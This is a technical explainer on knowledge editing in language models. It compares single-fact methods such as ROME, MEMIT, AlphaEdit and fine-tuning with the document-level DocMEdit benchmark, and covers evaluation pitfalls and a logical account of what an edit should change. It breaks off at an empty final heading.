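# Updating a language model when a whole document changes: document-level knowledge editing compared with single-fact editing

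## How a single fact is edited in a language model

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model says about the world without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it on single facts, such as a person's employer or the city where an institution has its headquarters. Often, though, many facts change at once, as when an article is revised. Whether methods built for single facts also work for these document-level updates is a separate question.

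A language model is a neural network that takes text split into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it adds one token, reads the longer text, and adds another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers in its matrices. Training adjusts the weights over a huge body of text until the right next token becomes probable, and after that they stay fixed. A fact from the training text therefore remains in the weights even after it stops being true. Retraining would fix this, but Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that it can be prohibitively expensive for a large model.

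Researchers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Inter Miami, plays in, Major League Soccer). A model can recall the triple if it predicts the object when given a prompt built from the subject and relation. Single-fact editing changes the object that the model predicts, with the goal of leaving every other answer unchanged.

### One edit and its tests

The dataset CounterFact holds 21,919 edits to facts that are true in the real world, each with a false replacement. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built it from falsehoods on purpose: a model starts out giving them low probability, so a success cannot come from something it was already inclined to say. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and the tests on it look like this:

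| Test | Other names | Example prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | efficacy, reliability | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
| Paraphrase | generalization | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
| Locality | specificity | "The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in" | Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow |

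Each record has ten locality prompts, all about other subjects that share the old object. An edit that changed the target subject's location from Ankara to Glasgow, but also did so for many other subjects in Ankara, would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

The other standard dataset, ZsRE, consists of questions with true answers, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service. The right answer must be the model's top prediction, which is a stricter test than ranking above one alternative. The locality questions are a much weaker test because they are drawn at random. The Panzer record, for example, is paired with a question about the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. Meng and colleagues found that these questions detect little damage, because an edit's unintended effects fall mostly on related subjects.

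### Computing new weights directly

The best-known editing methods calculate a change to a few of the model's weight matrices. They are based on a claim about where a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stores facts. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention block that moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each position separately.

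To find out which of these parts matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the tokens of the subject, so that the model tended to stop predicting "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored selected internal states to their values from the first run. If this brought back the right answer, those states carried the fact. Over 1,000 facts, the states that mattered most before the end of the prompt were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring feed-forward outputs there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

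They then treated the second matrix of a feed-forward block, $W$, as a memory. The vector that enters it at the last subject token is a key $k$, which stands for the subject. The vector that comes out is a value $v$, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, rewrites one entry:

1. Run the subject through the model behind several short random texts and average the vectors that reach $W$. This gives the key $k_*$ for Gazi University.
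2. Search by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that, substituted for the output of the block, makes the model continue with "Glasgow". A penalty keeps the continuation of "Gazi University is a" close to what it was, so that the university remains a university. No weight has changed yet.
3. Replace $W$ with the matrix $\hat W$ that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ exactly and disturbs the older entries as little as possible.

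The third step is a least-squares problem with a closed-form answer:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ \hat W k_* = v_*$$

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values already in memory. Nobody can list them all, but the formula needs only $C = KK^{\top}$, which can be estimated, up to a scale factor that cancels out, from 100,000 key vectors sampled from Wikipedia text. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the wanted value and the present one. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. Multiplying it by some other key $k$ shifts the old output by $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, which tends to be large when $k$ resembles $k_*$, so the edit is most likely to affect similar subjects. Because the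 key encodes the subject and not the relation, two edits about the same subject interfere with each other.

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0% on edit success, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on locality, compared with 78.1% on locality for the unedited model. But ROME edits only one fact at a time, and using it repeatedly severely degrades the model.

MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts together. The difference, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) lays it out, is that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality while MEMIT adds the new facts to the squared error alongside the old ones. The solution is

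$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

where $\Delta$ is the change added to the old matrix $W_0$, the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to edit, those of $M_1$ are the values wanted for them, and $R$ is the error of the old matrix on the new facts. $C_0$ summarises the old keys, as $C$ did, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how heavily old knowledge weighs against new. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. It works upward from the lowest and recomputes the keys as it goes, because a change in one layer alters what the next receives.

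After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on edit success, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on locality, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, which is about chance level. Both methods store a fact in one direction only. An edit to "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not carry over to "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which needs a separate edit.

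MEMIT in turn degrades when edits come in successive batches. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricts the directions in which the matrix may move. It computes a projection matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ holds keys from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and solves for an update that passes through $P$:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

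Here $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and $I$ is the identity matrix. Because $\Delta K_0 = 0$, the output for every key in $K_0$ stays the same however large the update is. After 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA-3 (8 billion weights), AlphaEdit kept edit success on CounterFact at 98.9%, while MEMIT's fell to 65.7%. Locality still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because the method treats small eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ as zero. It presumably doesn't fully cover the neighbours in CounterFact.

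Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the success, paraphrase and locality scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, edit success on LLaMA-3 fell to 49%. The method failed on the newer models Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with ZsRE edit success below 1%. They also read the edited models' output and found it incoherent, but could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the released code was the cause. A test that only compares two probabilities would not detect this incoherence, whatever its cause.

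### Fine-tuning on the new statement

The simple alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training. It computes how each weight should change to make the new object more probable after the prompt, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats until the model predicts the object with high probability. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J this way, edit success reached 100%, but locality fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Restricting each weight to a narrow range around its old value brought locality back to 78.6%, but the edit then worked on only 47.9% of paraphrased prompts. Results like these gave fine-tuning a reputation as a weak baseline.

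That reputation is due in good part to how people ran fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the code of existing fine-tuning editors trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it and never returned to that fact, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole set many times. For 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3, switching to ordinary passes, with no other change, raised a standard editor called FT-M from 75.3% to 99.7% on edit success and from 67.2% to 91.8% on paraphrases. Averaging each step over a batch of facts then reduced the harm to the model's general abilities. Their final method sustained 100,000 edits and also worked on a model with 72 billion weights. The drawback is that a new edit requires another round of training on the accumulated list, or has to wait until there are enough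 edits for a batch.

Training almost any block in any layer also gave near-perfect edit success. This fits poorly with the idea that facts are stored in particular middle layers. ROME's formula works as intended in the layer where it is applied, but its success is not strong evidence that this layer has a special role in storing the fact.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

In-context editing changes no weights. The new fact is placed before the question in the prompt, and the edit succeeds if the model's answer switches from the old object to the new one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a method called ICE, in which the prompt contains only the new fact and the question. For example, a sentence placing Gazi University in Glasgow is followed by the question. IKE, another common version, adds a few worked demonstrations that show the model how to answer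 in line with a supplied fact.

A long list of edits will not fit in every prompt, so the new facts sit in a store outside the model. For each question, a search component called a retriever fetches the matching entries, and the model answers from a prompt that includes them. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes retrieval in its definition of in-context editing, which consists of a frozen model, a base prompt, and a set of retrieved texts joined to that prompt.

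Locality then depends on the retriever. The model answers a question about the Turkish Red Crescent as before if the retriever fetches nothing, but may answer wrongly if it fetches the Glasgow sentence. The old fact also remains in the weights. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes learned special tokens that make a model ignore the supplied fact and return to its original answer.

### What realistic testing did to the scores

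By 2025, papers on weight editing routinely reported edit success close to 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, ACL 2025) reported an average of 38.5% under realistic testing, compared with 96.8% under the usual scoring. The researchers took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat got wrong from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited in the right answers one at a time with six methods, starting from the original model each time. Both averages cover the same methods, model and questions, and differ only in the scoring.

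The usual scoring relied on teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. Let $x$ be the question, $y^*_1, y^*_2, \dots$ the tokens of the right answer, and $\hat y_j$ the model's prediction for position $j$. Under teacher forcing,

$$\hat y_j = \arg\max_v\ p(v \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1})$$

so the model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens already in front of it. In real use it has only its own earlier output, $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{j-1}$. Take the question of who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, with the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and count each word as one token. Suppose an edited model would begin with "Marie". A user would get an answer about the wrong person. Under teacher forcing the evaluator discards "Marie", supplies "Wilhelm", and the model may well complete the name, for a score of two out of three. The evaluator also stops after the third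 word, since the right answer has no fourth. One edited model in the study, left to run on, wrote Röntgen's name over and over.

Yang and colleagues measured these effects separately, using Llama-3-8b on 3,000 of the questions. The table gives edit success in percent, and each row uses more realistic scoring than the one above it. The GRACE and WISE methods store edits in memory modules added to the model.

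| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Model's own tokens, cut at the right length | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| The same, with a language model as judge | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| The same judge, model stops by itself | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| The same, with task instructions in the prompt | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

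According to the paper's abstract, teacher forcing is the most severe problem because it leaks both the content and the length of the answer. In these results, the length matters far more. Supplying the correct tokens raises scores by at most a few points for every method except WISE, though the gain is larger when the prompt contains instructions. Cutting the output at the right place adds more than 40 points for every method and almost 80 for FT-M. Many edited models produce the new fact but then keep generating text.

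GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%) lower the 38.5% average. With the better methods, a single edit worked somewhat more than half the time (61.1% for FT-M, 58.5% for ROME and 55.2% for MEMIT). The same change of scoring cut the average over three models from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the questions were not unusually hard. After 1,000 edits applied one after another, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly, and those edited with FT-M about 40%. The study did not test in-context editing, and it predates the repaired form of fine-tuning. For the weight edits in common use, the single-fact baseline is much weaker than the early papers implied.

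Evaluation practice has only partly changed. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that teacher forcing is still widespread in editing evaluations. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the model's own output as a core measure. *HoReN* (2026) also scores the model's own tokens, but it fixes the output at the length of the right answer, so it still leaks that length, which is the larger of the two leaks.

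An edited model can answer an isolated prompt correctly but fail when the context or wording changes. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) preceded the prompt with a sentence mentioning something closely tied to the old object, such as the iPhone for a fact about Apple. MEMIT's success rate fell from 90.9% to 72.7% when they built those sentences around rarer words. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) used negated questions, to which the new object is the wrong answer, and concluded that most of the apparent success came from shortcuts that linked the new object to the subject largely regardless of the question.

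## What it means to update a whole document

In the standard single-fact tests, a model answers with a word or a short phrase. But updating an encyclopedia article means finding the statements that are no longer true, writing new ones and leaving the rest alone. *DocMEdit* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned this job into a test of knowledge editing called document-level model editing, and introduced a dataset for it, also named DocMEdit.

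### The definition

In one very short item from the dataset, the old document is a single sentence describing the Belle Bay Formation as a metamorphosed formation that crops out in Newfoundland. The new fact is that the Andersons Cove Formation lies on top of it. After the edit, the model should output the old sentence followed by a new one stating this fact.

In general, a model $\mathcal{M}$ receives a document $x$ and outputs a document $y = \mathcal{M}(x)$, which consists of the sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$. An editing method then changes the model using a set of facts $F = \{f_1, \dots, f_m\}$. The edited model $\mathcal{M}'$ receives the same $x$ and should output

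$$y' = \mathcal{M}'(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{f_j}$$

The sums stand for joining sentences into a text. The $s_i$ are the old sentences, which should reappear unchanged, and the $s_{f_j}$ are new sentences, each of which $F$ must support.

CounterFact tests locality on answers about other subjects, while DocMEdit tests it on the other sentences of the same document. An editing method could therefore preserve every old sentence about Belle Bay but damage the model's output about other formations, and DocMEdit would not detect the damage.

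Zeng and colleagues identify three features of the task: the input and output are both documents, one edit may involve several facts, and the targets are extrapolative, meaning the expected output cannot be derived from the edited facts alone. Earlier benchmarks had some of these features. MQuAKE, for instance, is a dataset of questions that a model can only answer by chaining facts together, so it also has several facts per edit, but its answers are short phrases.

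### Building the dataset from Wikipedia

DocMEdit consists of real revisions to Wikipedia. The construction has four steps:

1. Take the introduction of each article from the Wikipedia snapshots of 1 November 2023 and 1 November 2024. The older version is the document to update, and the newer one is the target.
2. Keep the article only if the newer introduction mentions at least one entity (a person, place, organisation or other named thing) that the older one does not. Many revisions only change the style, and this filter is meant to remove them.
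3. Collect sentences that mention one of the new entities and treat them as the facts to edit. In the published examples these come from other articles. The sentence about what overlies Belle Bay, for example, comes from the article on the Andersons Cove Formation.
4. Extract triples from the old document, the target and the facts, for the benefit of editing methods that need structured input. Keep only triples whose relation exists in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts.

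Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021) had already used the first three steps in *FRUIT*, where they compared snapshots from 2019, 2020 and 2021 to study how a program could revise Wikipedia articles.

The third step is weak because a sentence elsewhere that mentions the same new entity as an updated sentence probably supports it, but may not. In FRUIT's automatically collected data, only a third of the updates had any supporting evidence by this criterion. The others were superficial changes or unsupported new claims, which a model could only guess. Logan and colleagues therefore hired nine annotators, who spent about 500 hours on 914 test articles and removed every claim that the evidence did not support. The automatic and corrected versions of the changed sentences agreed well, with a word-overlap score of 83.7 out of 100.

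Zeng and colleagues also removed unsupported updates by hand. Comparing the result with the automatic data, they report scores of 81.2 for word overlap and 89.7 for entity overlap. They do not state how many items people read, but presumably it was only a sample of the almost 38,000 in the dataset.

The entity filter also determines what counts as an update. An introduction gains no new entity if it only changes "is" to "was" after someone's death or only loses a sentence. Such changes are common and matter to readers, but the filter drops them unless the same introduction also gained a new entity during the year.

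The finished dataset has 37,990 items and about 105,650 facts, or 2.78 facts per item on average. The next table compares its average lengths with those of three earlier datasets. "Target" is the output the model should produce, and "facts" is all the text to edit into the model for one item.

| Dataset | Target | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 6.65 | 39.14 |
| MQuAKE | 10.94 | 145.09 |
| ZsRE | 12.12 | 56.39 |
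| DocMEdit | 867.62 | 623.40 |

Zeng and colleagues do not name the unit of length, but it is almost certainly characters, since typical CounterFact answers are single words like "Glasgow" and "Ankara". A DocMEdit target is about 70 times as long as a ZsRE answer and 130 times as long as a CounterFact answer. The average target is still short, at 868 characters or roughly 140 words, so "document" here means a paragraph or two. In 73% of the items, the old and new versions together have fewer than 2,048 characters. The new facts are long by comparison, averaging about 100 words per item for a 140-word article.

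The 1.4 million extracted triples are much less clean than the text. The most frequent relation is "of", which accounts for 17% of them. The Wikidata relation "had as last meal" occurs 15,020 times, more often than "position held". Few Wikipedia introductions mention anyone's last meal, so the extraction program must have assigned ordinary sentences to relations that do not fit them. These errors matter even for methods that do not take triples as input, because some of the benchmark's scores also depend on triples extracted from the text.

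This kind of dataset also goes out of date. A model trained on text from after November 2024 may already have been trained on the new version of an article, in which case a correct output doesn't show that the edit worked. Zeng and colleagues mostly chose older models for this reason. Logan and colleagues faced the same problem and released their collection program so others could run it on later snapshots.

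### Related tasks

Several other tasks involve editing or updating with more than one sentence of text, and papers often discuss them together. They differ in what the editor supplies and what the model then has to write.

| Task | New material | Test prompt | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact editing | one triple | a question or unfinished sentence | a word or phrase |
| Passage editing with short answers | a passage | a question about the passage | a word or phrase |
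| Passage recitation | a question with a long answer | the same question, or a paraphrase | the long answer |
| Text revision | none for the model itself; evidence goes in the prompt | the old article and the evidence | the revised article |
| Document-level update | sentences from other articles | the old article | the revised article |

**Passage editing** means editing a model with free text that states several facts. *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests how well methods built for triples work from such text. Each update in the benchmark comes in three forms: a single triple, a passage that contains the same fact, and a list of all the triples ChatGPT could extract from that passage. The test question is the same for all three, so any difference in the score comes from the form of the edit.

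One of the benchmark's three datasets, WikiUpdate, contains 1,067 real changes. Wu and colleagues grouped Wikidata triples by subject and relation, then looked for groups whose current object differed from the one just before April 2021. For example, the United Kingdom's head of government changed from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. For the passage, they took the opening summaries of the Wikipedia pages on the subject and the object, and they used ChatGPT and a manual check to discard passages that did not convey the update. The other two datasets adapt false facts from CounterFact and MQuAKE. No real text supports these facts, so ChatGPT wrote a paragraph around each one, such as a paragraph in which the truck maker Iveco created the iPhone 5.

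WikiUpdate passages average about 199 words, more than the average DocMEdit target. They also yield 14.4 triples each, including details such as Sunak's date of birth. Passage editing can therefore put at least as much text into a model as a document-level update does. But the model only has to name the head of government, so it would pass even if it learned nothing else from the passage.

Later benchmarks test knowledge of each passage more thoroughly. *EvoEdit* (2025) introduces MRLF-Bench, which has questions at four levels. At the easiest level, the model fills in missing parts of the original text. The second level rephrases the text, the third adds specific constraints to the question, and the hardest requires reasoning over several pieces of information. Together, these questions test the model's grasp of much more of the passage than a single question does, but none requires the model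 to fit the new information into an existing article.

**Passage recitation** resembles DocMEdit in having long outputs, but its edits include the target text, while DocMEdit's do not. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes the usual passage recitation format as a main question, a paraphrase of it, a long reference answer that serves as the editing target, and a list of sub-questions about the details. A model can do perfectly on the main question by memorising the reference answer word for word. In DocMEdit, the edit consists of sentences written for articles on other subjects, so the model has to turn a sentence about the Andersons Cove Formation, for example, into one about Belle Bay.

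Memorisation is also easier if the editing prompt and the test question are the same. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) separates the two in modified versions of the benchmarks UnKEBench and MQuAKE. It uses a general prompt, "Introduce" followed by the topic, to edit in every passage, and keeps the original test questions and answers. This makes the edit less tied to one question, but the benchmarks still test passage editing.

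Zeng and colleagues say they were the first to propose a document-level task for model editing. This is true of revising a document on the basis of several facts, but *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) had already scored paragraph-length text from edited models. It found problems that a test of the next few words cannot reveal, such as drifting off the topic. It also found little to no correlation between its scores and the usual short-answer scores. That finding is probably the best argument for a benchmark like DocMEdit, because it means nobody can infer the quality of an updated article from a method's score on CounterFact.

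**Text revision**, the task in FRUIT, has the same output as a document-level update but does not try to change what the model knows. The system receives an old article and newer evidence about its subject, in both sentences and table rows, and writes the updated article. In the article on the Swedish rally driver Tom Kristensson, for example, the first sentence has to change because he now drives in a different championship, and his results for 2019 and 2020 need new sentences. The evidence also includes the number of rounds he won, but the updated article leaves it out. About 80% of the updates in the dataset require ignoring some of the evidence.

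Logan and colleagues trained systems on this task using T5, an older language model, and two of their findings carry over to DocMEdit. First, a system that copies the old article unchanged does well on ordinary word overlap, scoring 78.1 compared with 57.0 for a trained T5 model and 78.6 for EDIT5, a version adapted to editing. Logan and colleagues therefore scored only the updated sentences, on which a pure copy scores zero, and Zeng and colleagues adopted this measure. Second, even on the updated sentences, a T5 model that was not given the evidence scored 31.1, compared with 44.3 for the same model with the evidence. A model can earn much of the score without information about what changed, so a score well above zero does not by itself show that an edit worked.

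### Problems with the definition

DocMEdit's definition describes a change to the model, but Zeng and colleagues' test is partly text revision because they put the old document in the prompt. The prompt for every model contains one worked example of a document and its update, then the old introduction, and then a cue to write the updated version. The old introduction is both the input $x$ and the unedited output $y$ in the formula, so an ideal unedited model would simply copy it. Part of the score therefore reflects how faithfully a model copies text from its prompt, which has little to do with the knowledge stored in the model.

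How much of the task remains knowledge editing depends on the method. In-context editing puts the retrieved facts in the same prompt as the old article. This is the same situation as in FRUIT, except that a retriever selects the evidence and the model has not been specially trained for the task. Weight editing leaves the facts out of the prompt, so the model has to recall them from its changed weights, even though the old article contradicts them. For example, the old introduction for Aremark, a Norwegian municipality, places it in Viken county, while the target places it in Østfold. A model with the new county in its weights has to contradict that part of the prompt while copying the rest.

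Neither version of the test covers arguably the most natural case, in which a user asks for a short article on Aremark without supplying any text. A model could therefore do well on DocMEdit and still place Aremark in Viken when it writes from memory.

The claim that one edit involves several facts also needs qualifying:

| Facts in the item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
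| Number of items | 18,002 | 7,233 | 3,451 | 2,078 | 7,226 |
| Share of items | 47% | 19% | 9% | 5% | 19% |

Almost half the items have one fact, and two thirds have one or two. The average is as high as 2.78 largely because of the 7,226 items in the last column, which have about 7.5 facts each and contain more than half of all the facts in the dataset. One-fact items still differ from CounterFact items, because the model has to find the right place in a document and preserve the text around it. But they don't test whether a method can handle several related facts, and they strongly affect any average over the whole dataset.

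Even the items with more facts may contain less information than the count suggests, because the dataset counts supporting sentences, which can repeat each other. The introduction on Ashaghy Gushchular, a village in Azerbaijan, comes with two facts, taken from the articles on two nearby villages. Both state that the same three villages were part of Shusha District until 5 December 2023.

The same item also conflicts with the formula in a more basic way, because the formula keeps all $n$ old sentences and only adds new ones. The target for Ashaghy Gushchular adds a sentence about the former district, but it also changes the district in the first sentence from Shusha to Khojaly and deletes an alternative spelling of the village's name. Neither fact mentions Khojaly or the spelling, so these changes also violate the requirement that $F$ support new content. The triples extracted from the target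 don't include Khojaly either, so a score based on them would miss the replacement.

Aremark is a simpler case because one of the supplied facts supports the replacement by listing Aremark among the municipalities of Østfold. A model that followed the formula literally would keep the old sentence, add a new one, and place Aremark in two counties. FRUIT's EDIT5 system made a similar mistake with the politician Holli Sullivan. It added a sentence about her appointment as Indiana's secretary of state but left the article's opening unchanged, so the article still described her as a serving member of the state's House of Representatives.

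Logan and colleagues had avoided the problem in their own definition, which requires the new text to be faithful to the old article except where the evidence invalidates it. A small change would bring DocMEdit's formula into line with that. Let $K$ be the set of old sentences that are still correct once the facts in $F$ hold:

$$y' = \sum_{i \in K} s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{f_j}$$

A replacement then leaves an old sentence out of $K$ and adds a new one in its place, while a deletion only leaves the old sentence out. The hard part is deciding which old sentences belong in $K$. This is easy for Aremark, because the new fact and the old sentence both name its county. It is harder for Sullivan, because the new fact is an appointment and the outdated sentence is about a different office, so the model also has to know that she could not hold both.

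## How the facts in a document depend on one another

The link between Holli Sullivan's two offices is only one of the ways in which facts can depend on one another. This invented notice about two invented companies contains all the main ones:

> Aldmoor Group completed its purchase of Corven Robotics on 1 March. Ana Ruiz, who had run the company since 2015, stepped down the same day. Her successor, Tom Berg, reports to Aldmoor's chief operating officer, Mei Lin. The heads of Corven's divisions will report to him from 1 June.

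Suppose a model learned earlier that Ruiz owned Corven and was its chief executive. It also learned that Priya Nair, Corven's head of research, reported to Ruiz, and that the company had its offices in Leeds. The notice changes the owner, the chief executive and Nair's reporting line, although it does not name Nair.

### Kinds of dependence

The owner, the chief executive and the address are all facts about the company Corven. None of them implies another, so any one can change while the others stay the same. They depend on one another only inside the model, where editing the owner with ROME, for example, can disturb the address.

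The purchase caused both the change of owner and Ruiz's departure. Neither fact follows from the other, since companies often keep their chief executive when they are sold. But if a court later reversed the purchase, both facts would be in doubt, and two separately edited triples don't record that link. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the event the unit of an edit.

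A logical consequence usually depends on an old fact as well as a new one. If Aldmoor is a Canadian company, Corven now has a Canadian owner, but the notice gives only the new fact, that Aldmoor owns Corven. Researchers call such changes ripple effects. Cohen et al. (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested prominent editing methods on 5,000 edits and found that the methods did not consistently change related facts.

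Whether a statement is still true after the change depends on the time it refers to. "Ruiz is the chief executive" stopped being true on 1 March, but "Ruiz was the chief executive in 2020" is still true, and an edit that weakens every link between Ruiz and the job would damage that correct answer. Plain triples lack the dates needed to tell these statements apart. The notice also leaves a three-month gap in which readers can't tell whom Nair reports to.

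Reference is a dependence that comes from wording. "Him" in the last sentence means Berg only because of the sentence before. "The company" is riskier because the preceding sentence names two companies. A program that picks the wrong one produces a well-formed but false triple in which Ruiz used to run Aldmoor. Rewriting each sentence with full names removes this dependence, but the other kinds remain.

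### A definition of what an edit should change

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, used formal logic to define which other facts should change along with an edited one. They treat knowledge as a set of propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false. A language model $\Theta$ counts as knowing a proposition $k$ if it gives the matching answer $y_k$ to a test prompt $x_k$ with high probability:

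$$P(y_k \mid x_k, \Theta) \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon < 0.5$$

For Messi's birthplace, the prompt could be "Messi was born in" and the answer "Argentina". Let $\mathcal K$ be everything the model knows before the edit, and $\mathcal E$ the new facts. The deductive closure of a set, written $\mathcal B(\cdot)$, contains everything that follows logically from the set, including its own members. Liu and colleagues assume that $\mathcal K$ is closed, so the model already knows every consequence of what it knows. An edit then works as follows:

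1. Choose a deduction anchor $\mathcal A$, the part of $\mathcal K$ to hold fixed while working out the consequences.
2. Derive everything that follows from the anchor and the new facts together. This set, $\mathcal B(\mathcal A \cup \mathcal E)$, is the editing boundary.
3. Drop every old proposition that the boundary contradicts. With $\neg p$ for "not $p$", the dropped set is $\mathcal D = \{p \in \mathcal K \mid \neg p \in \mathcal B(\mathcal A \cup \mathcal E)\}$.
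4. Add the new facts to what is left and take the closure. The edited knowledge set is $\mathcal K' = \mathcal B\big((\mathcal K \setminus \mathcal D) \cup \mathcal E\big)$.

Suppose the new fact is that Berg is Corven's chief executive. This example ignores dates. The anchor contains the old facts that Corven has exactly one chief executive and that Nair reports only to the chief executive. The boundary then includes the propositions that Ruiz is not chief executive and that Nair reports to Berg. The edit removes the old propositions that Ruiz is chief executive and that Nair reports to her. It keeps the proposition that the offices are in Leeds, because nothing in the boundary contradicts it.

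Old propositions that survive one by one can still cause trouble together. Suppose the model also knows that Ruiz signs Corven's accounts and that only the chief executive signs them. If neither fact is in the anchor, the boundary contradicts neither, and both survive. But together they imply that Ruiz is chief executive, which the edit has just removed. The definition therefore has a consistency condition, under which nothing derivable from the surviving old knowledge may contradict the boundary:

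$$\text{for every } k \in \mathcal B(\mathcal K \setminus \mathcal D), \quad \neg k \notin \mathcal B(\mathcal A \cup \mathcal E)$$

### Anchoring nothing and anchoring everything

Liu and colleagues' first theorem is that if this condition fails, the edited set $\mathcal K'$ contains every proposition, which they call knowledge explosion. In that case, some $k$ follows from the surviving old knowledge while $\neg k$ is in the boundary, and both end up in $\mathcal K'$. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. For example, $k$ implies "$k$, or Leeds is in Peru", and $\neg k$ rules out the first half, so it follows that Leeds is in Peru.

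Two other theorems identify anchors that violate the condition, and the paper illustrates them with the Eiffel Tower. Suppose an edit places the tower in Tokyo. Let $p$ be "Tokyo is in Japan" and $q$ be "the Eiffel Tower is in France". The edit is compatible with $p$ alone, since the tower could be in Japan, and with $q$ alone, since Tokyo could be a place in France, but not with both together. Liu and colleagues call an edit non-local if the old knowledge contains such a pair.

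Some researchers argue that most editing research implicitly anchors no other facts when it makes an edit. The boundary then contains little more than paraphrases of the edit. For example, an edit that moves a tower to Tokyo doesn't determine which country the tower is now in, because that also requires the fact that Tokyo is in Japan. The edit also contradicts neither $p$ nor $q$ alone, so both survive, even though together they contradict it. This contradiction causes an explosion, in which every statement follows.

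On one reading, the tests in Cohen et al. implicitly assume that every old fact stays true unless the edit directly contradicts it. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. Under this assumption, the tower is still in France and Tokyo is still in Japan. Combining the edit with the fact about Tokyo implies that the tower is in Japan, while combining it with the fact about the tower implies that Tokyo is in France.

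The published proof for this case wrongly assumes that the anchor is consistent with the edit. The anchor contains $p$ and $q$, and the edit rules out both being true. The theorem still holds, because an inconsistent boundary contains every proposition and so contradicts anything that could survive. By the definitions, such a boundary also contains the negation of every old proposition, so editing drops all of $\mathcal K$ and leaves only the edit and its consequences, rather than making the edited set explode. The explosion theorem needs the extra assumption that the anchor does not contradict the edit.

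Every edit of this kind has a workable anchor. Liu and colleagues prove this by going through the old propositions in some order and keeping each one that is compatible with the edit and with those already kept. If the edit places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo and "Tokyo is in Japan" comes up first, the tower moves to Japan. If "the Eiffel Tower is in France" comes up first, Tokyo moves to France. Both results are consistent, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer the sensible one.

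### What a description of the event adds

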